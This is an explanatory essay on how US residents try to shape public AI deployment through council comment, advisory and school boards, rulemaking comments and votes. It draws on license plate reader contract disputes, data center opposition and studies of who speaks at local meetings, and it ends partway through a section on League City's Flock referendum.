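# Do Public Comment and Local Democratic Channels Steer AI Deployment?

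## What channels does the public have, and what would count as steering?

Public bodies in the United States buy and run a growing range of AI systems. Police departments use license plate readers, which photograph passing vehicles, identify their plates and store the records for later searches. School districts license chatbots for students. State agencies write rules on how government offices and companies may use automated systems. Residents can speak about these decisions at meetings, sit on advisory boards, or send written comments. These channels are older than AI, and people have argued for decades about whether they change anything. Most of the evidence is American, and the rules differ from state to state.

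In Alder Creek, an invented city, the police chief wants software that watches live video from street cameras and alerts officers when it detects a gun. The vendor offers a lower price if the local school district signs up too. Four bodies have some say. The city council votes on the police contract. A privacy advisory board appointed by the council reads the contract first and makes a recommendation. The school board decides whether the software goes into its buildings. A state agency has proposed a rule on AI video analysis that would bind both the city and the district.

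### Public comment and public hearings

At a council meeting, the elected members decide on the purchases that reach them, but staff may buy without a vote below a certain contract value, called the approval threshold. During public comment, any member of the public may speak, usually for one to three minutes. Nearly every local government offers public comment. CLOSUP's *Use of public comment opportunities at jurisdiction's main governing Council/Board meetings*, based on a spring 2025 University of Michigan survey of local governments, puts the share in Michigan at 96%. It was 95% in places with fewer than 1,500 people and 99% in those with more than 30,000. These figures show only whether a government offers public comment, not how many residents use it or what results from it.

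The legal right to speak is much patchier than the practice. Open-meeting laws, also called sunshine laws, require public bodies to give notice of their meetings and hold them in public. All 50 states had such a law by 1976, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Open Meeting Laws and Freedom of Speech*, but the laws generally guarantee access and leave speaking to local choice. Wisconsin is a clear case. Its law lets citizens attend and observe, and a council may add a comment period if it wishes, as the Wisconsin Department of Justice explains in *As a private citizen, do I have a right to speak at my city council's public meetings?*

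Texas used to work the same way. Most bodies allowed comment, but some took it at the end of the meeting, after the vote, and slides from the Texas Attorney General (2021) list that practice as one motive for a 2019 change in the law. The Texas Government Code's *Open Meetings* chapter now requires councils, county governments and school boards to hear anyone who wants to address an agenda item, before or during their consideration of it. California's Brown Act, reprinted in San Bernardino County's *Ralph M. Brown Act* (2026), goes further by also letting people speak on anything else within the body's jurisdiction. Since July 1, 2026, city councils in places of 30,000 or more people must also take comments by phone or video, with the same time allowance as in person.

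North Carolina requires less, just one comment period a month. Wilson (2026) notes in *Reference Guide for Local Government Public Comment Periods* that if a council cancels its only meeting that month, it does not have to offer a replacement. Wilson also explains that the federal Constitution adds little. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that members of the public have no general constitutional right to a hearing from bodies that make policy, and the First Amendment does not oblige officials to listen or respond. Once officials open the floor, though, the First Amendment requires their restrictions to be reasonable and viewpoint-neutral, so the Alder Creek council could limit everyone to two minutes but could not hear the software's supporters and silence its critics.

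A public hearing is different, though people often use the two names interchangeably. It is a meeting, or part of one, that the law requires before a particular decision, such as a rezoning, and speakers should keep to that subject. Buying software does not normally require a hearing unless a local law mandates one.

Officials generally don't have to answer the speaker in either setting. The City of Piedmont's *Participate in a City Council meeting* describes rules typical of California. Speakers get three minutes, don't have to give their name, and can't give their time to someone else. Emailed comments go into the record, but nobody reads them aloud. After public comment, the council deliberates and votes, and may ask further questions.

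### The agenda limit

Suppose Alder Creek already has license plate readers, and a resident uses public comment to ask the council to cancel them. In California the council cannot grant the request that night. It cannot even debate it. The Brown Act requires a local body to post its agenda at least 72 hours before a regular meeting, and bars action or discussion on anything that the agenda leaves out. Members may reply briefly, ask a clarifying question, refer the speaker to staff, ask staff to report back, or direct staff to put the matter on a future agenda. There are exceptions for emergencies and, by a two-thirds vote, for urgent matters that came up after the posting. Texas has a similar rule. Under the section of the Texas Government Code titled *Inquiry Made At Meeting*, officials may answer an off-agenda question with facts or existing policy, and may discuss only whether to schedule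 the subject for later. Wisconsin is looser: members may discuss what a speaker raises but may not act on it, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Is there a right to participate in public meetings?*

The rule sensibly protects residents who like the plate readers and had no warning that the council might cancel them, since a vote on the spot would cut them out. But it also makes existing tools harder to challenge than new ones. Opponents of the gun-detection software speak minutes before a scheduled vote on it, while opponents of the plate readers first have to persuade someone to schedule a vote and then have to win it.

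Speakers who do not know this tend to take the silence as contempt. In Riverside, California, the council cut speaking time from three minutes to two for one meeting and heard 76 comments, which could have taken nearly four hours at three minutes each. About a week later, it gave the mayor power to make the same cut on crowded nights. Councilmember Philip Falcone told a local paper that council meetings are "business meetings held in public", according to the Raincross Gazette's *Six Months In, the Public Comment Debate Is Still About Whether Speaking Changes Anything*. Keith Nelson, a former chair of the city's ethics board, thought the council had the wrong approach: "Change the way you govern, so there's less public comment."

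### Advisory boards and school boards

An advisory board is a standing or temporary group of appointed residents or experts whose recommendations officials may reject. Unlike speakers at a public meeting, its members get time, documents and the chance to question staff. The Alder Creek board, for example, might spend a month finding out how long the vendor keeps the video. The public's access to a board depends on whether open-meeting law applies. The Brown Act covers any board, "decision making or advisory", that a council creates by formal action, so the public may attend and comment at its meetings. A panel that the police chief put together informally seems to fall outside that definition. The general rules don't require a council to explain why it ignored its board, though a city can add that requirement to the ordinance that creates the board.

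A school district is usually its own government, with its own budget and contracts, so if Alder Creek's council rejects the gun-detection software, the school board can still buy it. Several states protect public comment more firmly at school boards than at other public bodies. Louisiana requires an opportunity for comment before any school board vote, and New Jersey requires school boards to set aside part of every meeting for comment, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Arkansas's general open-meeting law gives the public no right to take part, but a 2025 act requires school boards to allow comment at each meeting, according to LegiPlex's entry for *Arkansas Senate Bill SB90* (2025). The agenda limits in California and Texas also apply to school boards. California's new remote-comment duty covers city councils, county boards and large special districts, but not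 school boards.

### Written comment on proposed rules

The fourth channel, notice and comment, is the only one in which officials must respond. An agency publishes a proposed rule, accepts written comments from anyone, and must consider them before it issues the final rule. Agency officials make the decision. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court said that federal agencies must consider and respond to significant comments.

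Whether an agency must respond to a comment depends largely on whether the comment is "significant". Levin (2025), in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, reports that courts commonly count a comment as significant if it is relevant and would require a change in the rule if the agency accepted it. Agencies may pass over comments that are obscure, purely speculative, or buried in a long document. The content of a comment matters much more than the number of people who make it. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court halted a federal air pollution plan because the agency had not given a reasoned response to one objection. The four dissenters replied that only one comment in a voluminous record had raised the objection, and that it had done so ambiguously.

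Agencies can satisfy the duty by explaining why they disagree. States have their own procedures, and a model act for the states includes a similar duty to give reasons. If Alder Creek's state follows it, a resident who sends test records showing that the software mistakes umbrellas for rifles is owed an explanation, but one who writes that she dislikes cameras probably is not. The duty applies only to rules, and an agency that simply buys the software has not proposed one. Federal law also exempts general statements of policy from the procedure.

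### What counts as steering

Public input steers a decision when officials decide differently than they would have, with the same budget and the same facts, had nobody spoken. The decision they would have made never happens, so anyone who wants to know it has to infer it from how officials voted or talked beforehand, from the reasons they gave, or from what similar cities did without a protest.

Steering is easy to misjudge in both directions. A crowd may fill the Alder Creek chamber on the night the council rejects a contract, but if most members had already decided to reject it, the crowd did not steer the decision. Or the police chief, expecting an angry meeting, may drop a face-matching feature before the proposal reaches an agenda. Nobody speaks, the council approves, and the minutes show no public influence, although the prospect of public comment changed the purchase. Lawyers in an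 American Bar Association section made this argument about federal rules in a letter that Levin quotes, writing that "Knowing this, agencies anticipate the comments." The result therefore depends on whether D₀ is what would happen without tonight's speakers or without public comment altogether.

Outcomes also differ in size. The scale below runs roughly from least to most.

| Outcome | In Alder Creek | What to check before crediting the public |
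| --- | --- | --- |
| No effect | The council approves the contract as drafted | Whether staff had already changed the draft to avoid a fight |
| A reply | The chief answers questions and the contract stays the same | Nothing, since the decision did not move |
| Conditions attached | The council approves, but the vendor must delete video after 30 days | Whether the draft or the vendor's standard terms already included the limit |
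| Delay | The council postpones the vote or adopts a moratorium, a temporary official halt | Whether the vote would have slipped anyway, for money or legal review |
| Refusal | The council votes the contract down | Whether it had the votes or the budget in the first place |
| Reversal of an existing use | The council cancels the plate readers it already has | Whether the contract was expiring, the price had risen or state law had changed |

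The scale includes a reply because notice and comment guarantees one and because many residents would think it counts for something, but a reply does not meet the definition of steering. The middle rows are only loosely ordered. A deletion limit that nobody checks may matter less than a six-month delay, and a delay that ends with the original contract unchanged may matter less than either.

### Arnstein's ladder

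An older and much better-known scale instead measures how much power citizens hold over the result. Sherry Arnstein, who had been chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal program for poor urban neighborhoods, set out its eight rungs in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). She does not consider the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, to be participation at all. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are "tokenism", in which people may hear and speak but officials still decide. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. Arnstein gives public hearings as an example of consultation. She counts advisory committees as manipulation when officials use them as a rubber stamp, and as placation when members do advise but can be outvoted or overruled.

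On Arnstein's ladder, none of the four channels rises above placation. A low-ranked channel can still steer a particular decision, because the ladder ranks how participation is arranged, not what results from it. In one of Arnstein's own cases, planners in Denver assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents pointed out that the same shops gave them credit and cashed their checks. The two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead, so the program changed even though officials kept all the formal power.

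Arnstein was frank about the simplifications. Real programs might have 150 rungs, and neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc.

### Influence is not representation

If the public is not a single bloc, knowing that input changed a decision does not tell us whose input it was. Suppose a dozen homeowners from Alder Creek's wealthiest neighborhood persuade the council to move the cameras from their streets to the main road through a poorer neighborhood. This counts as steering, and belongs under "conditions attached" on the scale, whether or not most of the city wanted it. Conversely, most residents may favor a strict deletion limit, but the council may ignore the few who turn up to say so.

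Responsiveness is the degree to which officials' decisions follow what the public, or even a small part of it, wants. Elizabeth Ayala, a former Riverside resident, credited that city with being responsive in customer-service ways, then asked the Raincross Gazette's reporter, "So responsive to who?" The same question applies to written comments, even though anyone may submit them. Levin summarizes the legal scholar Jonathan Weinberg's argument that agency officials pay closest attention to industry and other practiced commenters, and that the procedure cannot put ordinary citizens on an equal footing with them. Weinberg still thinks it produces better-informed rules. Evidence about who speaks at local meetings therefore cannot show whether speaking influences decisions, and a council that follows its speakers closely may be moving away from what most residents want.

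## Which AI decisions ever reach a public meeting?

Many AI tools never come before a council. Staff buy them with a city purchasing card, join another government's contract, accept them as gifts, or find them added to software the city already owns. Residents can still object during public comment, but officials have nothing to vote on and may not know the tool exists. By contrast, building a data center, which houses the computers that train and run AI models, often requires a zoning change, and that means a public hearing and a vote.

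### One purchase, stage by stage

Suppose Alder Creek goes ahead with its gun-detection software. Only one of the six stages below reliably involves a vote.

| Stage | In Alder Creek | Does anyone have to vote? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Need | The police chief decides that officers need earlier warning of guns | No |
| Pilot | The vendor connects ten cameras for 90 days, free of charge | Usually not, because the city pays nothing |
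| Funding | The council adopts an annual budget with a line for police technology | Yes, but on the budget as a whole |
| Contract | The city signs for two years | It depends on the price and on local rules |
| Renewal | The city extends the contract | It depends again, and a shorter or cheaper extension may escape a vote that the first contract needed |
| Software update | The vendor adds face matching to the same product | Usually not, if the price stays the same |

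A budget vote is a poor occasion for debating software because council members approve many items at once. *All the Chief's Men*, an account by Have I Been Flocked, critics of the license plate reader company Flock Safety, describes a dispute about this in Coralville, Iowa. The police chief had signed the city's Flock contract, and when residents objected, Mayor Foster replied that the council had approved the plate readers as a line item in the budget. Residents continued to object at a September meeting where the city adopted a policy for using the cameras, but by then the city had already bought the system.

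The pilot stage can matter as much as the budget. If Alder Creek's police have used the software for three months before the contract reaches an agenda, a council member who votes no is taking it away from them.

### What city staff told researchers

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) is an interview study of procurement, which is how public bodies buy goods, software or services. Between December 2023 and June 2024, the researchers interviewed 19 employees of seven U.S. cities, mostly technology managers and privacy staff, with a few purchasing specialists. They asked each person to describe an example of an AI purchase and what was difficult about it. Four team members coded the 23 hours of audio by theme, and the researchers checked the interviews against the cities' purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates.

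All seven cities already used AI from outside vendors, and five could not build their own. Employees mentioned plate readers, gunshot detection, school bus routing and software that summarizes public meetings. For a large purchase, a city typically publishes a request for proposals, vendors submit bids, staff score them, and the city signs a contract with the vendor it chooses. In one city, ten employees gave each vendor 1 to 15 points on criteria such as the qualifications of its project team. Some cities required a council vote on every contract and others never required one, so the same software could come before a public meeting in one city but not in another.

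The researchers conclude from interviews with employees that cities most often acquire AI without formal competition between vendors, but they did not count purchases. Even without competition, a council can still vote on the contract. The sample also leans toward large cities, because the researchers recruited through their own contacts and introductions from them. In a village where the council looks at nearly every bill, more AI may come to a vote. The interviews are strong evidence that cities have ways to acquire AI without a vote, but much weaker evidence of how much AI they acquire in each way.

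### The routes around a vote

AI purchases can most easily avoid a public meeting by costing less than the approval threshold. For very small sums, staff may need only a purchasing card. One technology director told Johnson and colleagues that below a figure in the tens of thousands of dollars, there was little to control other departments' purchases or even make them visible. A procurement director explained that thresholds sort purchases by risk, using dollar value as the measure. That is reasonable for furniture but works badly for AI, because a cheap subscription can expose residents' records or influence who gets a benefit.

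The contract size that triggers a council vote varies widely by city. Denver's charter requires council approval for contracts over $500,000, while San Francisco's has long set the general threshold for Board of Supervisors approval at $10 million. In Everett, Washington, the council approved a $225,000 contract with Flock in May 2024, according to the City of Everett's contract record. In Denver, that contract's price alone would not have required a council vote.

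Cooperative purchasing, which procurement staff call piggybacking, lets one government use a contract that another has already negotiated. The council may still vote on the purchase, but piggybacking skips the months of drafting and bidding in which a resident or an advisory board might have heard about it. Johnson and colleagues also found that cities often accepted the existing terms without renegotiating them. If the first city's contract doesn't limit how long the vendor keeps video, the second city's probably won't either.

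A spending threshold uses price as a stand-in for risk, so it never applies to a free tool, however risky the tool is. One city in the study ran a generative AI pilot for $5. In another city, an employee used a free transcription tool that had no proper way to get consent from the people it recorded, and a technology leader worried that the vendor could use government conversations to improve its models.

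Gifts can also bypass public meetings. Johnson and colleagues cite New Orleans, where the data company Palantir donated its predictive policing software as philanthropy. Grants are less of a gap, since a council may have to vote to accept the money, but a grant can fund a tool for its first years without the cost appearing in the city's own budget. Cities can choose whether to close the gap for gifts. One large city in the study sends everything from a vendor, including donations, through a central review and requires a contract that describes the work.

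Software updates may be the hardest route to close, because they can add AI without anyone in the city doing anything. Vendors added AI features to products under existing contracts, and staff in several cities struggled to turn them off. Some vendors refused to let cities opt out. One city stopped paying for Zoom, the video-meeting service, because staff were uneasy about its AI notetaker, but a city can't easily drop its email or payroll software. The agenda limit makes this worse for residents, as it does with any tool already in use.

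Finally, employees use consumer chatbots at work. Johnson and colleagues list ChatGPT among the free services that fall under cost thresholds, and in some cities individual employees could start using such tools without telling anyone. If a council or school board rejects a paid product, that does not stop staff from opening free accounts.

### Who knows what the city is using?

An AI inventory is a list, usually public, of the AI systems that a government uses. In principle, a resident could compare it with the council's minutes to work out what share of the systems ever came to a vote. But an inventory can include only the systems its compilers know about. One city employee told Johnson and colleagues that the city had "never purchased anything AI related", while coworkers there knew of AI purchases. Another city routes its purchases through one online system, and an analyst there was fairly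 confident of catching any AI that came in. Few of the other cities had such a centralized system. A short inventory may therefore mean that a city uses little AI or that it knows little about what its departments use.

Three of the seven cities had an internal AI review that could also cover free and low-cost tools. These reviews stop some purchases. In one city, a data officer rejected a product after the vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". No resident spoke about it at any meeting, but the officer's authority came from an AI policy that the city council had adopted, so a single public vote shaped later purchases that never reached the council. In other cities, reviewers could not refuse purchases, and these went ahead even when vendors failed to meet the city's standards.

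A surveillance ordinance is a local law that requires notice, a written use policy and a council vote before agencies use surveillance technology. It applies based on what a tool does instead of what it costs, so it covers some tools that spending thresholds miss. Unless the ordinance defines surveillance very broadly, it doesn't cover a chatbot that drafts letters to tenants.

### Denver's plate readers, with a vote and without one

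Denver police had more than 100 Flock cameras when a two-year extension of the contract came before the city council in spring 2025. Weeks of public outcry preceded the vote, according to the Denver Gazette's *Denver mayor extends Flock contract despite privacy concerns* (2025). On April 8, the police department quietly switched off the feature that let agencies across the country search Denver's records. The coming vote may have prompted that change, though the timing alone cannot prove it. In May the council unanimously rejected the extension.

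Denver Mayor Mike Johnston's office extended the city's contract for Flock license plate readers through October without the council's approval, then added five more months at no extra cost, which again avoided a vote, according to Government Technology's *Denver Mayor Extends City's Use of Flock License Plate Readers*. Residents packed a town hall to demand that the city turn the cameras off, but Johnston had announced the second extension a few hours earlier. Colorado Politics' *Anger grows as Denver mayor extends Flock camera contract* (2025) put the crowd at close to 700, while Axios' *Public outrage grows against Johnston over Flock contract renewal* (2025) put it at more than 250. Either would be a large turnout for a software contract.

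Elsewhere, contract renewals have given councils a chance to set conditions or drop a vendor. Oklahoma City's council renewed its Flock contract by 5 votes to 3 but added an amendment that restricts police access to the data, according to Oklahoma City Free Press' *City Council votes to renew contract for controversial Flock cameras*. Lee's *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* describes two more cases. The council in Dunwoody, Georgia, twice delayed its renewal over security and privacy, then approved it after negotiating more safeguards. The council in Fitchburg, Wisconsin, declined to renew for 2027 and gave police 120 days to find another provider. Fitchburg is one of several cities that have dropped Flock.

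A renewal is in some ways a better time for public input than the original purchase, because by then people know how the tool behaves. Johnson and colleagues note that cities had to sign before they could use a vendor's system at all, and several employees regretted terms they had agreed to before problems appeared. A long contract delays that second look. In East Palo Alto, California, the council voted in December 2025 for a three-year Flock renewal, and three members assured residents that the city could cancel if anyone misused the system. As residents' concerns grew, the council kept the contract against its staff's advice, though the city had no option to cancel for a refund, according to the Mountain View Voice.

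### Data centers have to ask

If existing zoning does not allow a data center, the developer needs the council or county board to change the zoning or grant a special permit, generally after a public hearing. The developer's application puts the project on the agenda, so opponents don't have to. If officials do nothing, the data center isn't built, whereas license plate readers that are already installed keep running.

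Where zoning already permits a data center "by right", staff must approve a plan that meets the written standards, so there may be no vote for residents to influence. Opponents have begun to fight these approvals too, according to Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE*.

The most recent national count, by the climate company Relae (formerly Carbon Direct), found that community opposition stopped 16 U.S. data center projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). Local governments formally denied seven of them, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew five (McLaren 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Relae puts the planned investment at $64 billion.

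Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, reports much higher numbers because it includes delays. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 projects blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026, worth about $130 billion. In the second quarter, the group counted 45 projects worth $68 billion, more than half of the large projects it began tracking in that period, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Some delayed projects may still be approved, so the 45 may not all be victories for opponents.

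Both groups sell advice or reports about local opposition, so they have some interest in finding a lot of it. The counts are also rough. Carbon Direct's *Why AI data centers are being blocked* maps 46 projects that opponents blocked, stalled or drove to withdraw between January 2024 and mid-May 2026, but its yearly cancellation figures add up to more than 50. It has investment figures for only 35 of the 46, and the company derived some of those itself.

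Most planned data centers were uncontested in January 2026, when activists or residents were fighting 99 of 770, according to figures from the climate and energy publication Heatmap in Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'*. About 40% of the projects that met sustained opposition were canceled, a high rate for local politics, and the rest were approved or still waiting. Using a wider measure, Egan, writing for the market research firm Industrial Info Resources, compared 112 canceled or delayed projects with about 1,697 active ones that had planned construction starts from 2025 through 2027.

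Officials have also begun to restrict data centers before anyone applies to build one. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes a six-month moratorium in Harpersville, Alabama, and one that runs through 2031 in Independence County, Arkansas, though neither place had a proposal pending. More than 60 towns, cities and counties had adopted a moratorium or a restrictive ordinance by the time Heatmap published *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash*. In November 2026, voters in dozens of cities approved limits or bans, according to AFP's *'We're not for sale'* (2026).

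### How much of the difference does the vote explain?

Hundreds of Denver residents failed to get 111 cameras switched off, while local boards have been rejecting data centers worth billions of dollars. The obvious difference is that a developer often cannot proceed until officials approve the project in a public vote, whereas Denver's mayor could proceed without one. Opponents know when to show up for a required vote, and each member has to take a position in front of them. If the required vote is what matters, adding speakers to a meeting with no decision on the agenda has very little effect, while a smaller group that speaks before a binding vote can have considerable influence. The developers who withdrew also fit this explanation, since some probably did so because they expected to lose.

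But data centers and software differ in other ways. A data center is enormous, and its neighbors worry about their water, their electricity bills and the character of the area, while few people see a city's software. When the council of St. Joseph County, Indiana, rejected a data center, Heatmap listed very vocal concern about water among the reasons. Refusing a data center may also be easier for officials, because the town only gives up revenue it never had. Dunwoody's mayor, Lynn Deutsch, defended the city's plate readers by pointing to shoplifting that had closed stores and eliminated hundreds of jobs.

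Carbon Direct offers another explanation, in which the hearing matters less than the organizing that precedes it. In the seven disputes it examined closely, the most consistent complaints were about secrecy, such as nondisclosure agreements between developers and local officials. It also says that once a project meets organized opposition at its first public hearing, the political outcome is largely settled. But Carbon Direct's set contains only projects that were blocked, withdrawn or stalled, so it can't show whether secrecy was just as common among projects that went through. It also can't show whether people would have organized so well without a vote to influence.

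Some projects would also have been delayed without local opposition. Power constraints and shortages of grid equipment contribute to delays around the world, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). A developer who can't get electricity may be happy to let people blame the delay on opponents.

A vote can stop a project only if the project needs that approval to go ahead. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center, and construction began weeks later (Fortune, 2026). Denver's council voted unanimously against a contract, but the mayor had another way to keep the contract going.

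Denver is the closest case here to a controlled comparison, because the city, the cameras and the controversy stayed the same while a vote was required at some times and not at others. But it can't separate the effect of voting from the effect of who decides. The council disliked the contract and the mayor wanted it, so moving the decision from one to the other might have changed the result even without public input. The Oklahoma City and Dunwoody cases suggest, more modestly, that a council that has to vote will often attach conditions even when it approves.

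Data centers could provide a better test, because some need a rezoning vote and others can be built by right, without one. A researcher could compare how often the two kinds fail where opposition is equally strong. If the projects that need a vote fail far more often, the vote is probably a major reason. If the rates are similar, the size of the buildings and their burden on neighbors are the better explanation, and requiring votes on software would change less than the Denver case suggests.

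## Who speaks at local meetings, and do they represent the public?

Even when a decision reaches a public vote, very few residents speak about it. Martin and Venugopal (2026) found in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* that about 1 in 1,000 registered voters in California speaks at a city council meeting in a given year. Speakers there and in Massachusetts are older, whiter and more often male than other voters. Whether they also hold unusual opinions depends mostly on how much more often one side of a dispute speaks than the other.

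### Matching speakers to voter records

Martin and Venugopal collected recordings of 25,414 council meetings in 115 California cities between 2015 and 2024. Software transcribed the meetings and separated the voices. A language model then identified many speakers by name, because people at the podium usually introduce themselves. The researchers found about 70% of the named speakers in state voter registration records and looked up many of their addresses in property records.

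| | Speakers | Other registered voters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average age | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Women | 47.8% | 52.6% |
| White, non-Hispanic | 62.3% | 45.9% |
| Democrats | 53.7% | 48.2% |
| Homeowners | 74.0% | 70.3% |

The racial gap is the largest, at 16 percentage points. For comparison, white people's share of voters in 2022 was about 7 points higher than their share of voting-age citizens. The two gaps use different baselines, but speakers seem to be considerably less representative of the public than voters are.

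The matching of speakers to voters is imperfect. When the model and a human checker both found a name, their last names agreed exactly only 74% of the time. A wrong match replaces a speaker with another voter, which probably makes the gaps look smaller than they are. But names of African origin were more common among the speakers the researchers could not match, which would exaggerate the racial gap somewhat.

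The earlier and better-known study, *Who Participates in Local Government?* (Einstein, Palmer and Glick, 2019), is from Massachusetts, where many towns list speakers' names and addresses in their minutes. The researchers used those minutes to identify people who spoke about new housing at planning and zoning meetings in 97 cities and towns from 2015 to 2017. They matched 83% of 3,123 speakers to the voter file. Speakers were on average eight years older than voters in general, and more likely to be male, longtime residents and homeowners. In one town where the researchers also checked property records, 78% of 85 speakers owned their homes, compared with 61% of the town's population.

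Many speakers are also regulars. In the California data, 27% of speakers appeared at more than one meeting, but they accounted for 62% of all appearances. The median regular spoke at six meetings. A council member in Alder Creek who has heard "the community" object to three police contracts in a row may have heard mostly the same people each time.

New England town meetings are an extreme case because the people who attend vote on the town's business themselves. Rolheiser and Saiz, in *Is Participatory Democracy Representative?*, surveyed six of these meetings in Massachusetts. About 2% of adults attended, and 60% of those said they had been to each of the last five annual meetings. These regulars made up 1.2% of adults and had lived in town for 30 years on average, 12 years longer than occasional attendees. People at the meetings were more likely than other residents to be married, white,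 homeowners and municipal employees, though their homes were not worth noticeably more than other people's.

The same pattern appears outside the United States. Rolheiser and Saiz review research on participatory budgeting, in which residents help decide how to spend public money, and similar schemes. In five Spanish cities, participants were disproportionately male, older, better educated and members of associations. In Rome, 0.55% of the population took part, and educated, middle-class people over fifty were overrepresented. Even online petitions in Scotland drew disproportionately from people with high incomes and free time.

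School boards have a further problem, because their decisions mainly affect children, who can't vote. *The Democratic Deficit in U.S. Education Governance* (Kogan, Lavertu and Peskowitz, 2021) compared voters in school board elections with the students in those districts in four states. The two groups differed considerably in their demographics, and the gaps were widest in districts where most residents were not white. The study covers voters rather than speakers, but it matters for testimony because parents who object to a chatbot in their children's classrooms are addressing board members who may owe their seats to people without children in the schools.

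The studies in California and Massachusetts compare speakers with voters, so they leave out everyone who isn't registered. That includes noncitizens, who may have the most to fear from police departments that share license plate data with federal agencies.

### Would easier access bring different people?

These gaps may exist because attending a council meeting can take an evening, a babysitter and a long wait, which only some people can manage. If so, letting residents comment from home should bring in a more representative group. The pandemic provided a test, since meetings moved online within weeks.

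In *Still Muted*, Einstein, Glick and colleagues (2021) returned to the Massachusetts towns to study online housing meetings from March to September 2020. They matched 798 commenters in 76 towns to the voter file. The share of commenters who were white was 13 points higher than among voters overall, the share over 50 was 22 points higher, and the share who owned homes was 25 points higher. These gaps were about as large as at in-person meetings. But 2020 was an unusual year. The pandemic was especially hard on renters and on Black and Hispanic residents, who may have had less time for meetings, while the protests over police violence may have encouraged some of the same people to take part.

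Martin and Venugopal studied what happened when cities ended remote public comment. In their sample, 96 cities offered live comment by phone or video during the pandemic, and 61 of them ended it between 2021 and 2024. They compared the change in each city that ended remote comment with the change in cities that had not yet done so. This comparison is valid only if the timing was unrelated to who was speaking. That is fairly believable, because city clerks mostly gave mundane reasons, such as an expired software contract or a stranger disrupting a video meeting.

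One paper estimates that ending remote comment reduced the number of speakers by about two per meeting, from an average of 16 before the pandemic. The paper's abstract presents this as a real drop, but neither estimate was statistically significant (p = 0.33 and p = 0.21), so there may have been no effect. The mix of speakers by age, sex, race and party did not clearly change either.

Opposite effects in different cities may cancel out in the average. In cities where speakers had been relatively old, their average age fell by 3.6 years after remote access ended, perhaps because residents with health problems stopped taking part. Where speakers had been younger, the average age rose by 5.9 years, perhaps because working people dropped out, though that estimate is less certain. Subgroup results like these are more likely to be flukes, especially when the overall effect is close to zero.

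California's new requirement to allow remote public comment covers every city in Martin and Venugopal's sample. Their results suggest that it will help some people a lot, such as residents who can't leave home, but that councils will hear from perhaps two more people a night and the mix of speakers' ages and backgrounds will stay much the same.

### How a minority can fill a hearing

Most speakers at local meetings have a definite request, though officials sometimes dismiss them as cranks. *City council meetings amplify broader civic voices* (University of Michigan, 2026) describes an analysis of nearly 1,560 comments from 15 Michigan city councils in 2023. Almost 90% of the comments called for the council to do something or address a specific issue, and about 94% of those mentioned at least one local matter, most commonly public services, housing or public works. The researchers, from the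 University of Michigan and Washington University in St. Louis, analyzed recordings of 259 meetings and found little evidence of people talking at length about things unrelated to local government, according to Bridge Michigan. They did not study who the speakers were, so councils still have to guess how many other residents would make the same requests.

Speakers' age, race and home ownership don't help much in guessing whether their views match the public's. Suppose 60% of white residents in Alder Creek oppose the gun-detection software, and 40% of other residents do. If the city's voters and speakers had the same racial mix as those in Martin and Venugopal's sample, about 49% of voters and 52% of speakers would be opposed. The white share of speakers would be 16 points higher than that of voters, but this would raise opposition among speakers by only about three points.

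What can change the result enormously is that people who oppose something are often more likely to speak than people who favor it. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, meaning the number of people opposed divided by the number in favor:

odds among speakers = odds in the population × (opponents' speaking rate ÷ supporters' speaking rate)

The ratio of opponents to supporters among speakers equals the number of opponents in the city times the share of them who speak, divided by the same product for supporters. The size of the city cancels out because it scales both products equally.

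Suppose Alder Creek has 50,000 adults, of whom 20,000 (40%) oppose the software and 30,000 support it. If one in 500 opponents and one in 5,000 supporters speak, the council hears 40 opponents and 6 supporters. Opponents make up 87% of the speakers, even though most adults in the city are in favor. Because opponents are 10 times as likely to speak, the ratio of opponents to supporters is 10 times as high at the hearing (6.7 to 1) as in the population (2 to 3).

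In this city, opponents would outnumber supporters at the podium if they spoke just over 1.5 times as often, far below the ratio of 10. A larger turnout doesn't by itself make the speakers more representative, because only the ratio of the two rates matters. If remote access doubled both rates, the council would hear 80 opponents and 12 supporters, which is still 87% opposed. Remote access makes a hearing more representative only if it raises the quieter side's speaking rate by a larger factor.

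At the online Massachusetts housing meetings, 61% of participants opposed new housing, 13% supported it and the rest were neutral. At the in-person meetings, 14% had been supportive. Opponents outnumbered supporters online by 4.7 to 1. If residents were evenly divided on these projects, opponents must have spoken at 4.7 times the rate of supporters, and if 60% of residents were in favor, at about seven times the rate. Demographics do not explain the gap, because no more than 21% of comments were supportive in any group by race, sex, party or home ownership.

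Einstein, Palmer and Glick report that speakers opposed housing much more than the general public did. But without an outside measure of public opinion, the council can't use the formula to work backward from a hearing. An 87% hostile hearing could come from a city that is 40% opposed with a speaking ratio of 10, or from one that is 69% opposed with a ratio of 3.

### The League City referendum

League City, a Houston suburb of 120,000 people, provides an unusually good outside measure of whether speakers represent the public. Its police began installing Flock cameras in late 2022 and had 55 by 2026. Mayor Nick Long proposed a referendum after hearing from residents worried about abuses of the cameras in nearby cities, according to ABC13 Houston's *League City voters could decide whether Flock cameras are used* (2026). Long told the Texas Tribune that residents of all political stripes were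 on both sides (Runnels, 2026, *Houston-area voters will get to decide fate of Flock cameras*).

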